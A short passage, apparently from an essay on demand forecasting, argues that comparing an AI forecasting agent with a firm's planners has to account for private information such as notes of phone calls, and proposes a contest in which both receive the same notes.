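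For firms, the comparison would also have to include private information. The planner may learn from a phone call that a retailer has stocked the product in its last store, but an agent can use that fact only if somebody has recorded it where the agent can find it. If the firm keeps notes of such calls, an agent could read them for all thousand products, which no planner has time to do. A contest like M2, in which the agent and the firm's planners received the same notes and forecast the same products, would show whether the agent uses the notes as well as the planners do.
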